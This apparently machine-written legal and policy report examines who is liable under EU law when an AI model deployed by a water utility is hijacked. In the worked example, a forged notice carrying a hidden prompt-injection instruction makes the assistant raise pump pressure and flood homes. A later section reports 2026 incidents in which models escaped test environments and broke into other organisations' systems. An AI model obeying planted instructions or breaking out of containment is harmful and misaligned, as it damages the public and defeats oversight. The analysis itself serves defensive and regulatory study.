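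For the water company's assistant, it is hard to say who has more control. The water company is the frontend operator. The application's vendor and the model's developer both resemble backend operators, because the vendor writes the standing instructions and the developer can change the model overnight. The developer has more influence over how easily an attacker can hijack the assistant, while the water company has more influence over what the assistant can do once hijacked. The group gives no method for weighing these two kinds of control against each other.

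The group's proposal for strict liability would probably not cover the assistant anyway. It is limited to technologies that typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mostly things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots. This boundary does not suit infrastructure, where an office program can cause a street to flood. It is also hard to draw because there is little data on how often particular AI systems cause harm, so a firm might learn only in court which kind of liability applied to it.

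For other technologies, the group relies on fault liability with stricter duties. Operators have to choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it. Producers have to design and describe their products so that operators can do this, and they have to keep monitoring the products after the sale.

The group also wants operators to answer for autonomous systems as employers answer for their staff. Some national laws make employers pay for an employee's wrongdoing without further conditions, while German tort law exempts employers who chose and supervised the person carefully. The group would decide whether a machine has done something wrong by comparing it with a human being, or with similar machines once these are better than people at preventing harm. A clerk who closed every report of a burst pipe because a letter said to would be careless, so the attack would be a weak defence for the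 water company under this test, at least in countries with strict rules for employers.

### What happens when evidence is missing

Victims normally have to prove what caused their loss. The Expert Group proposed three exceptions that could matter after an attack.

Producers would have to build in logging wherever logs are typically essential for finding the cause of harm and the cost is proportionate. If the records are missing, or the victim cannot get reasonable access to them, the court would presume that the records would have proved the victim's point unless the defendant proves otherwise. In the group's example, two self-driving cars collide after exchanging signals about which should go first, and one owner refuses to hand over her car's data. The court would presume that her car had signalled the other to go first and then driven on anyway. An operator that loses a case because its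 system kept no records could recover the money from the producer.

Logging has limits, however. The group would not require it for a talking doll with AI, because the records would include children's conversations, and it prefers better security as protection against a stranger hacking the doll. The water company's logs would raise a similar privacy problem because they would contain customers' letters. Logs are also of little use to someone who cannot interpret them. The water company could avoid the presumption by handing over everything it has, and the owner of the car might have to pay an expert more than the car was worth.

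The group's second exception applies when a firm breaks a legal safety rule, including one on cybersecurity. If the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the firm would have to prove that it was not at fault, that its product was not defective or that breaking the rule did not cause the damage. Suppose someone breaks into a home network in a way typical of insecure household devices, and the victim can show that an internet-connected kettle did not meet the legal standard. The producer would then have to prove that the attacker got in through another device. The group considered giving a matching advantage to firms that follow the rules, but decided against it because threats change faster than rules. The victim would still have to show that the firm broke a rule, which again requires an expert if the AI system is complex.

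The third exception applies to firms that together supply what the group calls a "commercial and technological unit". If the victim can show that some part of the unit caused the damage but not which part, each firm would be liable for the full amount, and the firms would have to divide it among themselves afterwards. Otherwise, firms could avoid liability by splitting a product into separate components. The group's example is a burglar alarm that fails to alert the police. The firms behind the alarm, the smart home system and its software platform have contracts about how the parts work together, and they form a unit. The internet provider is usually not part of the unit, because any other provider could replace it. By the same logic, the water company's vendor and the model's developer might form a unit if they market their products together, while a cloud provider that rents out interchangeable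 computers probably would not be part of it.

### How an attack blurs the answer

The attacker is most clearly at fault, but the visitor has little chance of finding out who wrote the letter. The Expert Group recognises this problem and suggests that states could compensate people seriously injured through cybercrime as they compensate victims of violent crime, but that would not pay for a car. The visitor therefore has to claim against someone who should have stopped the attack, and that claim is weaker than one against the attacker.

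A contract can make it easier to hold someone liable. In another of the group's examples, a cloud provider fails to secure its servers, and an unknown hacker deletes a customer's photos. The provider would normally be liable because it had a contract with the customer and did not protect the files. The visitor in the earlier example has no such contract. Even strict liability may not help, since some traffic laws exclude it when a third party intervenes. The group considers that exclusion problematic when someone hacks a connected car.

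Which firm had the most control also depends on the attack. It is probably the water company if the attacker used a hidden instruction, the developer if the attacker poisoned the training data, and the vendor if the attacker stole an access token the vendor had stored. A legislator who names one liable party therefore has to choose before knowing what the attack will be. Zech adds that automation moves control from users to manufacturers, and that machine learning moves part of it from programmers to whoever trains the system. Data suppliers may also influence the outcome, although the victim will probably never know who they are.

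Control also changes over time. The group would hold producers liable for defects that appear after the sale, as long as they control the updates, and for failing to provide an update that safety requires. This works well if one producer supplies all the updates, but the water company's assistant changes in several places. The developer may release a new version of the model, the vendor may rewrite the assistant's instructions, and a contractor may give it access to another program. Each change could be harmless alone but make the attack possible in combination with the others. To find out who was in control when the assistant closed the reports, an investigator would have to reconstruct the whole system as it was that day.

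The investigator may not even be able to establish that there was an attack. Language models also make mistakes without being attacked, and the assistant might have closed the reports because it misread an ordinary letter. The group discusses a similar case, in which a shop's delivery robot injures a pedestrian. The robot may have been defective from the start, the shop may have missed an update, an employee may have overloaded the robot, a hacker may have manipulated it, or teenagers may have jumped on it. The group suggests that if the causes for which the shop is responsible are together much more likely than the others, the shop should have to prove that none of them led to the injury.

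Whether this helps the pedestrian depends on how the court classifies the hacker. Suppose the possible causes are the missed update (30%), overloading (15%), a hacker (40%) and everything else (15%). The shop is responsible for the first two, but their 45% total is not enough. If a hacker could only have got in because the shop had missed the update, however, the shop is arguably responsible for the hacker's 40% too, for a total of 85%. In attacks on AI systems, the attacker has usually used a weakness that somebody left open, so the result often depends on whether the court treats the attack as an outside event or as a consequence of poor security.

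The group's rule on joint liability also helps victims less when the attacker is unknown, because they must first show that some part of the unit caused the damage in a way that makes someone liable. Suppose the visitor's car was worth €20,000. The probability that a failure by the vendor caused the damage is 40%, by the developer 20% and by the water company 10%, and there is a 30% probability that nobody could reasonably have prevented the attack. Judges in most continental countries want something close to certainty, so they might award nothing. Some scholars favour making each firm pay in proportion to the probability that its failure caused the damage. The visitor would then receive €14,000, but would have to collect it from three defendants.

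### Compensation or prevention

Several of these problems would disappear if the law always named one party that had to pay the victim. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, argues for making a single operator strictly liable for harm caused by a high-risk AI system, whether or not anyone was at fault. The operator would be whoever controls the system and profits from it. It could insure itself and pass on the cost through its prices. Victims would no longer have to work out which of several overlapping rules applies to which firm, and most rules about disclosing evidence would become unnecessary.

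The Expert Group would add operator liability to the producer's liability, which would give the victim another possible defendant without making clear whom to sue first. Bertolini's proposal is better in this respect, but his definition of the operator also depends on control, and it is unclear who has control after an attack. He suggests that the law could instead use the AI Act's terms, provider and deployer. These are more precise, but they would bring back two defendants unless the law chose between them. An assistant that sorts customer mail also might not count as high-risk.

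Holding a single operator liable also postpones the dispute about control until the operator tries to recover the money from its suppliers. If the water company had to pay for the car, it would need to prove what the vendor or the developer did wrong, and the Expert Group notes that whoever pays the victim may have much the same difficulty proving its case as the victim did. A regional utility has more money and better records than the owner of a ruined car, but it is in a weak position against a foreign developer whose standard contract it had to accept.

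Zech and Bertolini differ on what liability is for. Zech treats it mainly as a way to make people control risks, so it matters a great deal which party pays. Bertolini puts compensation first. He finds no evidence that product liability has made firms invest more in safety, and thinks safety laws and firms' concern for their reputation have more effect. If he is right, legislators can place liability on whichever party is easiest to find and insure. Both arguments apply to cyberattacks. Victims need compensation, but if the water company always pays it, the developer has less reason to make its model harder to hijack.

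Zech points out that if the nearest operator pays despite having been careful, while a careless data supplier further away goes unnoticed, the supplier has less reason to be careful. Where nobody can work out who controlled the risk, he suggests that social insurance might compensate victims, who would not have to identify anyone responsible. Social insurance would not encourage anyone to prevent the next attack, so states would have to rely more on security rules and inspections.

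The Expert Group saw much less need for new funds. It considered them unnecessary where liability rules work properly, apart from the scheme for injured victims of cybercrime and funds for harm from uninsured or unidentified technology in areas with compulsory insurance. It also warned that if insurance is compulsory but nobody offers it, firms cannot use the technology.

Cyberattacks make this warning more serious. An insurer that covers 1,000 utilities, each with an independent 1% chance of a loss every year, can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never have more than 20. If all 1,000 use the same assistant and the same letter works on all of them, the insurer may have no claims for decades and then 1,000 at once. The average number of claims a year is the same, but few insurers could cover 1,000 claims in one year without state help.

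Some lawyers have proposed making AI systems legal persons, like companies, so victims could sue them directly. The Expert Group rejected this for liability purposes. An AI system could pay compensation only if someone gave it money or paid for its insurance, so the law would still have to decide who should pay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission did not take up most of the Expert Group's ideas when it proposed an AI Liability Directive on 28 September 2022. The proposal let each state decide when someone is liable and dealt mainly with evidence. According to *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), an analysis on the constitutional law blog Verfassungsblog, judges could have ordered firms to disclose documents about an AI system if the victim's claim was plausible. If the victim proved the other conditions of liability, judges would have presumed causation unless the firm rebutted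 the presumption. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where proving causation was excessively difficult.

These rules would have only partly helped the owner of the ruined car. The owner would still have had to prove that one of the firms was at fault, and that firm could have tried to rebut the presumption by blaming an unknown attacker. The proposal also apparently excluded cases in which an AI system only advised the person who made the decision. If a clerk at the water company had followed the assistant's advice to close the reports, the directive might not have applied, though judges could have interpreted the exclusion narrowly.

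In 2020 the European Parliament called for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems, which went much further than the directive later proposed. According to *AI liability directive*, the Parliament's own history of the proposal, work on the directive stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act and resumed in 2024. By 2025 members of the Parliament disagreed about whether a directive was necessary. In May 2025 the internal market committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary and wanted the Parliament to reject it.

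By then the Commission had announced, in February, that it planned to withdraw the proposal. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the Commission said it was doing so because it saw no prospect of an agreement. The Commission also said it would consider a new proposal or a different approach. The announcement came shortly after US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris. Verfassungsblog considers it possible that this influenced the decision, but notes that the proposal was in difficulty before the summit. The Commission approved the withdrawal on 16 July 2025 and published the notice on 6 October, according to its *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals* (2025) in the EU's Official Journal.

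Bertolini's study came out on 24 July, eight days after the Commission's decision, and still discussed withdrawing the directive as one of four options. He rejected withdrawal because he expected each state to make its own rules. Germany already had a law on automated driving, and Italy was considering a bill on AI. But he thought adopting the directive unchanged would be worse, since it would cause much the same confusion and make a better law harder to pass later. He would have accepted a revised version with a clear fault rule for high-risk systems, although he preferred strict liability.

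According to Verfassungsblog, the withdrawal will probably hurt victims more than firms, because the proposal would have made claims easier to prove, but firms would still have had to know each country's tort law. A separate EU directive on product liability covers defective software, but national law still governs the other questions. The outcome for the owner of the ruined car, and the time allowed to sue, may therefore depend on which country the street is in. In its comparison of national laws, the Expert Group found that Spain allowed one year for tort claims, while other countries allowed three to six. It warned that where the period is short, victims may lose their claim before anyone has identified the technology that caused the harm.

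## Whom European law holds responsible after an attack

National tort law would govern most of the claim for the ruined car, but four EU laws also apply to attacks on the water company's assistant. The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) and NIS2 impose duties on firms, and public authorities enforce them. Of the four, only the Product Liability Directive (PLD) lets injured people claim compensation.

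### A flood in one district

Suppose the assistant now not only sorts letters but also reads maintenance notices from equipment makers and can change the pressure settings at the pumping stations, although CISA and its partners advise against using language models for safety decisions. An integrator in the EU built the assistant on a language model hosted by a developer outside the EU. An attacker uploads a forged notice to the company's supplier portal, containing a hidden instruction to raise the pressure in one district overnight. The assistant follows the instruction, and several old water mains burst.

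The flood causes €4,000 of damage to each of 60 cellars. One resident slips on wet stairs and has €15,000 in medical costs and lost wages. A bakery loses ovens worth €45,000 and €10,000 in sales, and the water company spends €190,000 on repairing its mains. The damage totals €500,000, and the police never find the attacker.

### What the water company owes its supervisor

As a drinking water supplier, the company is covered by NIS2, which member states had to apply through national laws from 18 October 2024. Article 21 requires the company to take security measures that fit its risks and take account of the state of the art. These must include handling incidents, keeping services running and securing the supply chain, for which the company must consider the weaknesses of each direct supplier.

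The NIS2 directive leaves the details to the company. Galvão, Coelho and Campos (2026) worked through it with a large European manufacturer and describe in *Complying with Cybersecurity Legislation* how poorly such legal texts map onto technical controls. NIS2 has no rule on whether an AI agent may control a pump, so the water company has to decide and be able to defend its decision afterwards.

Under Article 20 of the NIS2 Directive, a company's managers must approve its security measures, oversee them and take training, and they can be liable if the company breaks the rules. After the attack, the company has 24 hours to send an early warning to its national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) or supervisory authority. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that. If the company is an essential entity, the maximum fine must be at least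 €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and its chief executive can be temporarily banned from managing it as a last resort.

None of this money goes to the households, and NIS2 gives them no claim. They could try to use a breach of its rules as evidence of fault in a national court, but how much that helps depends on the country.

### Who connected the assistant to the pumps

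The AI Act's cybersecurity rules for AI systems, in Article 15, apply only to high-risk systems. These include safety components in the water supply, and a component can count as a safety component if its failure endangers people or property. An assistant that sets water pressure probably qualifies, while one that only sorts letters probably does not.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their behaviour or output. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against data poisoning, adversarial examples and similar attacks. Ludvigsen (2025), in *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm*, points out that the article requires only "appropriate" cybersecurity, a weaker standard than the state of the art. He also doubts that anyone knows how to comply, since several of these attacks are unsolved technical problems.

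The integrator developed the assistant and sold it under its own name, so it is the provider and has to meet Article 15. The water company is the deployer, so it has to follow the instructions for use, have competent people oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the provider about serious incidents.

Article 25 can transfer the provider's duties to another party. Suppose the integrator sold an assistant for office work, and the water company's contractor later connected it to the pumps. This change of purpose would make the system high-risk, and the water company would become its provider. The integrator would then have to cooperate and hand over information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a use. The water company should therefore get the permitted uses in writing before buying, and check them before letting a contractor add a tool.

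Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components, including the model's developer, to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. This gives the integrator a legal basis for asking about the model, but a small integrator may still have little influence over the answers. In 2025 a European Union document listed guidelines on responsibilities along the AI supply chain as still in preparation.

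If the flood happens in spring 2027, these duties will not yet apply, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, they start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Systems in use before the deadline are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an operator that buys an assistant early may run it for years without Article 15 applying.

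### What the model's developer has to do

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes such a risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and assess and reduce risks on a European scale. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model and the machines it runs on. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

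Article 55 would help most against someone who steals the weights or misuses the model on a large scale, but it does little about a forged notice at one water company. The developer might have to report the flood if it learned about it, and its tests should have shown how easily the model follows hidden instructions. But the developer could comply fully and still sell a model that attackers sometimes hijack, because Article 55 sets no maximum success rate for attacks. If the integrator had chosen a smaller model, Article 55 would not apply, and the developer would mainly have to give the integrator documentation.

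### Component checks and the duty to report

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Whether it covers the assistant depends on how the integrator delivers it. According to its recitals, the law also covers a manufacturer's own remote service if the product cannot perform one of its functions without it, but not cloud services designed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. A program that the integrator installs at the water company is therefore a product, while a service that staff use only through a website generally is not. The developer's hosted model seems to fall outside the CRA in both cases, although it is the part that followed the hidden instruction.

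The integrator has to assess the security risks of its product, sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and provide security updates during a stated support period. It also has to check third-party components, including open-source packages. LiteLLM's October release showed that a valid signature is not enough. A careful integrator would also wait before installing new releases and watch what they do on a test machine.

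Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, even for products already on sale. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours through a platform run by ENISA. It must then send a notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. It must also inform affected users.

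The deadline starts only when the integrator finds out. The water company has to report the flood to its authority under NIS2, but no rule now in force clearly requires it to tell the integrator. The AI Act will require deployers to do so only from December 2027. Until then, unless the contract requires the water company to notify the integrator, the integrator may not find out in time to warn other utilities using the same assistant.

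If a high-risk AI system is also covered by the CRA and its manufacturer shows that it meets the CRA's requirements, it is treated as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act too. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but it also means that the CRA's rules, which were written for all kinds of software, may determine how well an AI system has to resist attacks specific to AI.

### Who compensates the households

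The European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive (PLD), makes manufacturers compensate people for damage from defective products even if they were careful. It confirms that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's machine or in the cloud, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and whether it covers software has long been uncertain. An update after that date brings an earlier AI system under the new rules only if it changes the system enough to count as a substantial modification.

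The Expert Group had argued that producers keep control of a risk as long as they control the updates, and the PLD adopts this idea. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the manufacturer could still supply updates and the defect came from software under its control or from a missing security update. If the developer changes the hosted model and the new version follows hidden instructions more readily, the integrator cannot avoid liability by showing that the assistant was safe on the day of sale, because it chose to build that model into its product.

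The households must prove a defect, their damage and the link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires, and a cybersecurity weakness can make it defective. How much safety the public may expect of a language model is debatable. Nobody knows how to rule out prompt injection, so a court could hardly require an assistant that never follows a hidden instruction, but it could reasonably require a system in which a stranger's document alone cannot raise the pressure in a water main.

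The PLD makes the proof easier in several ways:

1. If a claim is plausible, the court can order the integrator to disclose relevant evidence and, where proportionate, to present it in an understandable form. If the integrator refuses, the court presumes a defect.
2. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned. Missing logs count as a breach where the law requires logging.
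3. If the damage is typical of the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
4. If proof remains excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the households only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. They do not have to explain how the AI system works.

The integrator can try to rebut each presumption. Until December 2027 the second will be less useful than it looks, because an integrator cannot break the main cybersecurity rules of the AI Act and the CRA before they apply. The fourth presumption may therefore be the most important in the flood case.

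If a vulnerability made the product defective, the integrator, as its producer, is liable for the full damage even though a criminal exploited it. This removes much of the difficulty that the Expert Group saw in attacks by unknown outsiders, but the households still have to establish the defect. Only their own fault, such as failing to install an update on one of their devices, can reduce their compensation.

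If the model was also defective, its developer is liable as the manufacturer of a component. The two firms are then jointly liable, so a household can claim its full €4,000 from either, and the firms divide the compensation between themselves under national law. The developer could argue that its model was harmless until the integrator connected it to the pumps, and it avoids liability if it proves that the defect came from the assistant's design. Because the developer is outside the EU, households can also claim from its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. It is unclear who counts as the importer when customers use a model over the internet.

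Manufacturers can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law rules out this defence. The defence would be weak where the attack used a hidden instruction, because security agencies have publicly warned about prompt injection. It would be much stronger where the model contained a backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors escape every feasible test. The integrator might therefore avoid liability because the attack was so well hidden.

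The PLD compensates only natural persons, and only for certain kinds of damage.

| Damage from the flood | Amount | Covered by the PLD? |
|---|---|---|
| 60 private cellars | €240,000 | Yes |
| Injured resident | €15,000 | Yes |
| Bakery's ovens | €45,000 | No, because the bakery uses them only for business |
| Bakery's lost takings | €10,000 | No, because this is a purely financial loss |
| Water company's mains | €190,000 | No, because the company is not a natural person |

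The directive therefore covers €255,000, or 51% of the damage. If the water also ruined a freelancer's laptop that she used for both work and private purposes, she could claim for the laptop and her private photographs but not for her clients' files. The PLD would not cover a leak of customers' letters either, although data protection law provides a separate right to compensation.

The water company is normally a user of the assistant, so it is not liable for it under the PLD. It can become a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the assistant outside the integrator's control, for instance by connecting an office assistant to the pumps. Giving the assistant that access can therefore make the company responsible under both the AI Act and the PLD. The company could also be liable for the water itself, which the PLD counts as a product. If the forged notice had changed the chemical dosing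 and made people ill, the company would have supplied them with a defective product. Clean water that causes a flood is probably not defective.

The liability rules exempt free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity. If the hidden instruction worked because of a flaw in a volunteer's package, the volunteer owes nothing, but the integrator that built the package into the assistant is liable. A small software firm that sells a component can agree with the integrator that the integrator will not recover the compensation from it, but their contract cannot limit what the households receive.

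People harmed by a defective product have three years to sue from the day they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable firm. This improves on the shorter periods in some national laws. Claims normally end ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear.

### Who answers for what, and where the gaps are

| Law | Who answers | To whom | For what | From when |
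|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Water company and its managers | National authority or CSIRT | Security measures, choice of suppliers, reporting | National laws, due since 18 October 2024 |
| AI Act, Articles 15 and 25 | Integrator, or the water company if it changed the purpose | National market authority | Resistance to attacks | 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
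| AI Act, Article 55 | Developer, if its model carries systemic risk | AI Office | Testing, reducing risks, reporting, protecting the model | August 2025; enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| CRA, reporting | Integrator | CSIRT and ENISA; affected users | Vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents | 11 September 2026 |
| CRA, other duties | Integrator | National market authority | Secure design, component checks, updates | 11 December 2027 |
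| PLD | Integrator and developer; importer or representative if the firm is outside the EU | Injured people | Injury, private property, private data | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| National tort and contract law | Any of the firms | Households, bakery, water company | Depends on the country and the contract | Already in force |

The bakery has the weakest position. It has no claim under the PLD and has to rely on tort law unless its water contract gives it a claim. In Germany, a special law makes operators of pipe networks liable for escaping water even when they are not at fault, except in cases of force majeure. In a country without such a rule, the bakery may have to prove that the water company or the integrator was careless. The water company is somewhat better off because it has a contract with the integrator, but standard terms often cap a supplier's liability.

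There will also be a gap of about a year after 9 December 2026, when the households can sue under modern liability rules but the main security standards for the assistant do not yet apply. A court will therefore have to decide for itself how much security people may expect.

Responsibility is also unclear when products cause harm only in combination, such as AI agents that are each safe alone but leak data together. The PLD requires courts to consider the foreseeable effects of other products, and NIS2 makes operators responsible for the security of their whole network, but each vendor could still argue that its own product was not defective.

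### Whether language models can meet these rules

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are supposed to fill in some of the technical detail. Their draft standard prEN 18282 contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and is meant to support Article 15. Once the Commission has published the reference of a finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a provider following it meets the requirements it covers. A draft has no such effect. Slow progress on standards was one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

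Much will depend on how strong an attacker the tests must include, as the gap between Gray Swan's two automated attackers showed. If a standard required providers to test against prompt injection without specifying the attacker's strength, they could get almost any result.

Ludvigsen doubts that language models can meet the rules. He is mainly concerned with firms that use them to write security software or run defences. In his view, the CRA requires a precision that these models lack, and their opacity conflicts with the principle that engineers should understand every part of a secure system. He argues that even 99% accuracy is too low for a system that answers thousands of queries a second. At 1,000 queries a second, 99% accuracy would leave 10 wrong answers a second, or 864,000 a day.

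The argument is convincing for a program that must approve every connection to a network, but much less so for an assistant that reads 200 documents a day. There, the same error rate would mean two mistakes a day, which a clerk could catch. The argument also seems to overstate what the law demands. *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026) describes the Cyber Resilience Act as a law about process, which requires manufacturers to assess risks, deal with flaws and supply updates, but not to sell flawless products. Even the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities depends on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

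The CRA calls a vulnerability exploitable only if an attacker could effectively use it under practical conditions. If every known weakness counted, no product built on a language model could go on sale, because the models' weakness to prompt injection is public and may never be completely fixed. If ordinary software at the pumping stations had rejected any setting above a fixed limit, the forged notice would still have misled the model, but the mains would have been much less likely to burst. Ludvigsen himself accepts secondary systems around the model as one solution. The CRA therefore seems more a reason to restrict what a language model's output can trigger than a ban on such models.

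Mayoral-Vilches raises a different objection, which concerns AI agents that attack ordinary products rather than the security of AI products. Under the CRA, a manufacturer assesses its product before selling it and again only after a substantial modification, but AI makes it easier to find flaws that nobody knew about at the time of the assessment. He cites a study of 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits, in which the median time from publication to exploit fell from 771 days in 2018 to 5.3 in 2023 and zero in 2025. A product could thus pass every check and become easy to attack a week later without having changed.

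He proposes that defensive AI agents keep testing products throughout their life. In trials, such an agent cut the share of attack goals achieved from 79% to 14% on a humanoid robot and from 75% to 8% on a robotic lawn mower. He works for Alias Robotics, a security firm that develops agents of this kind, so outside tests would be more convincing. The fall in the median also covers only vulnerabilities that somebody exploited, which leaves out many others.

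The CRA partly addresses his concern. Even if the certificate goes out of date, the manufacturer must keep fixing vulnerabilities and updating the risk assessment throughout the support period, and may be liable under the PLD if it fails to supply a necessary security update. He is still right that a buyer learns little about the product's current security from the mark on the box. The water company would be safer asking how quickly the integrator has fixed past flaws.

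### The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The first test of Article 55 concerns developers whose models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews article cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

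Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* adds that she also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations, and that the targets included European websites. Google disclosed in September that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

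On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. It had asked them whether the break-ins affected organisations in the EU. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The dispute is about whether the AI Act applied to the tests. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not tests under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains. Some legal experts conclude that the incidents fell outside the Act because the developers were still testing their models. But a Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico says that although the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, they become applicable if a model leaves the test environment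 and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

Under the official's reading, the law would apply to a developer only once its containment had failed, so the duty to assess risks would start too late, after the damage. Bloomberg's sources describe another approach, which treats the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. That approach applies the duty before the damage but comes closer to regulating what the exemption was written to protect. The exception for real-world tests may not help the Commission much either, since it seems aimed at planned trials and these break-ins were unplanned.

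A better argument may rest on which models the companies were testing. If GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's test, was already on sale, the exemption for testing before a model goes on the market did not cover it, and the duties under Article 55 applied. The exemption is strongest for unreleased models, but even there Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that a developer cannot assume that a model it keeps in house is outside the Act. The timing could also limit any fine, because the known break-ins took place between April and July, when Article 55 already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce it.

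Even a large fine would not compensate anyone whose systems a model broke into. If an unreleased model escaped from a test and flooded the 60 cellars, the households would probably have no claim against its developer under the PLD, because a manufacturer is exempt if it proves that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

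## What official statistics say about attacks on European infrastructure

The main official figures on cyberattacks in Europe currently come from ENISA's yearly *Threat Landscape*. The agency takes most of its cases from publicly available sources and adds anonymised information from member states and members of a partnership programme. The report therefore omits attacks that were neither publicised nor passed on to the agency. The reporting duties in NIS2 and the Cyber Resilience Act should eventually give European authorities a record of attacks that does not depend on publicity.

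### What ENISA counted in 2025

*ENISA Threat Landscape 2026* (ENISA, 2026), published in September, covers incidents from 2025. ENISA analysed 8,257 of them, according to Help Net Security's *Europe's technology backbone is becoming a cyber target*. Of these, 51.3% were distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, in which an attacker floods a website with traffic from many machines until it slows down or fails. Another 39.5% were break-ins (unauthorised access), including data theft and ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

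The agency attributes 57.3% of incidents to ideology, 29.3% to money and 5.9% to espionage by state-linked groups. Most of the ideological attacks are DDoS attacks by political activists, and they do little damage. In the previous edition, only 2% of activists' attacks disrupted a service, according to WAM's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups, ENISA warns* (2025). CursDeGuvernare's *Peste 57% din atacurile cibernetice din 2025 asupra entităților din UE* reports that representatives of organisations in critical sectors call DDoS attacks background noise and worry mainly about ransomware.

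Public administration had the most incidents, with 31.8% of the total, followed by business services (8.5%), transport (8%), manufacturing (6.9%) and finance (5.6%). But DDoS attacks made up 81.8% of the incidents in public administration and only 38% of those in business services. Without DDoS attacks, about 480 incidents remain in public administration and about 435 in business services. Government websites are clearly the favourite target of hacktivists, but the figures do not show that intruders prefer public administration to business services. Ransomware claims made up 36% of the financially motivated incidents in public administration, and most of these claims concerned municipalities.

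Essential entities, as defined by NIS2, account for 72.9% of all incidents, according to CursDeGuvernare. Energy, health and drinking water are not among the five sectors with the most incidents, so each had at most about 460. For drinking water, a low number could mean that few attackers are interested or that utilities detect few attacks. The second explanation is plausible, since ENISA's comparison of sectors rates drinking water among the weakest.

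The totals also depend on what counts as one incident. In 2025, a ransomware attack on a Swedish IT supplier affected around 200 municipalities and regional authorities, which is one incident or about 200 depending on whether attacks or victims are counted. The *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the EU's own institutions, gives both figures for the institutions' partners, with 178 cases of malicious activity against 90 organisations. The distinction matters for AI because many organisations use the same few products. The Drift theft, for instance, was one campaign with hundreds of potential victims.

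### Two editions with six months in common

According to ENISA's *EU consistently targeted by diverse yet convergent threat groups*, the previous edition covers 4,875 incidents from 1 July 2024 to 30 June 2025. The first half of 2025 therefore falls into both editions. Adding their totals gives 13,132 incidents in 18 months, but this counts some incidents twice, and nobody can correct the sum without knowing how many appear in both.

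The later total is 69% higher than the earlier one, and each covers twelve months, but the difference is not a reliable measure of the rise in attacks because the agency probably did not collect and count incidents in the same way both times. In the earlier edition, DDoS attacks made up 77% of incidents, which leaves about 1,120 of other kinds. The later edition contains about 4,020 incidents of other kinds. If the agency had used the same method for both, at most 1,120 of these could have come from the first half of 2025, so at least 2,900 would have come from the second half. That would be more than five times the monthly rate of the earlier period.

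A real increase may explain part of the jump, but one that large more likely reflects a change in what the agency collected. Late discovery also contributes. The break-in at Salesloft, for example, happened during the period the earlier edition covered, but customers learned of it only afterwards.

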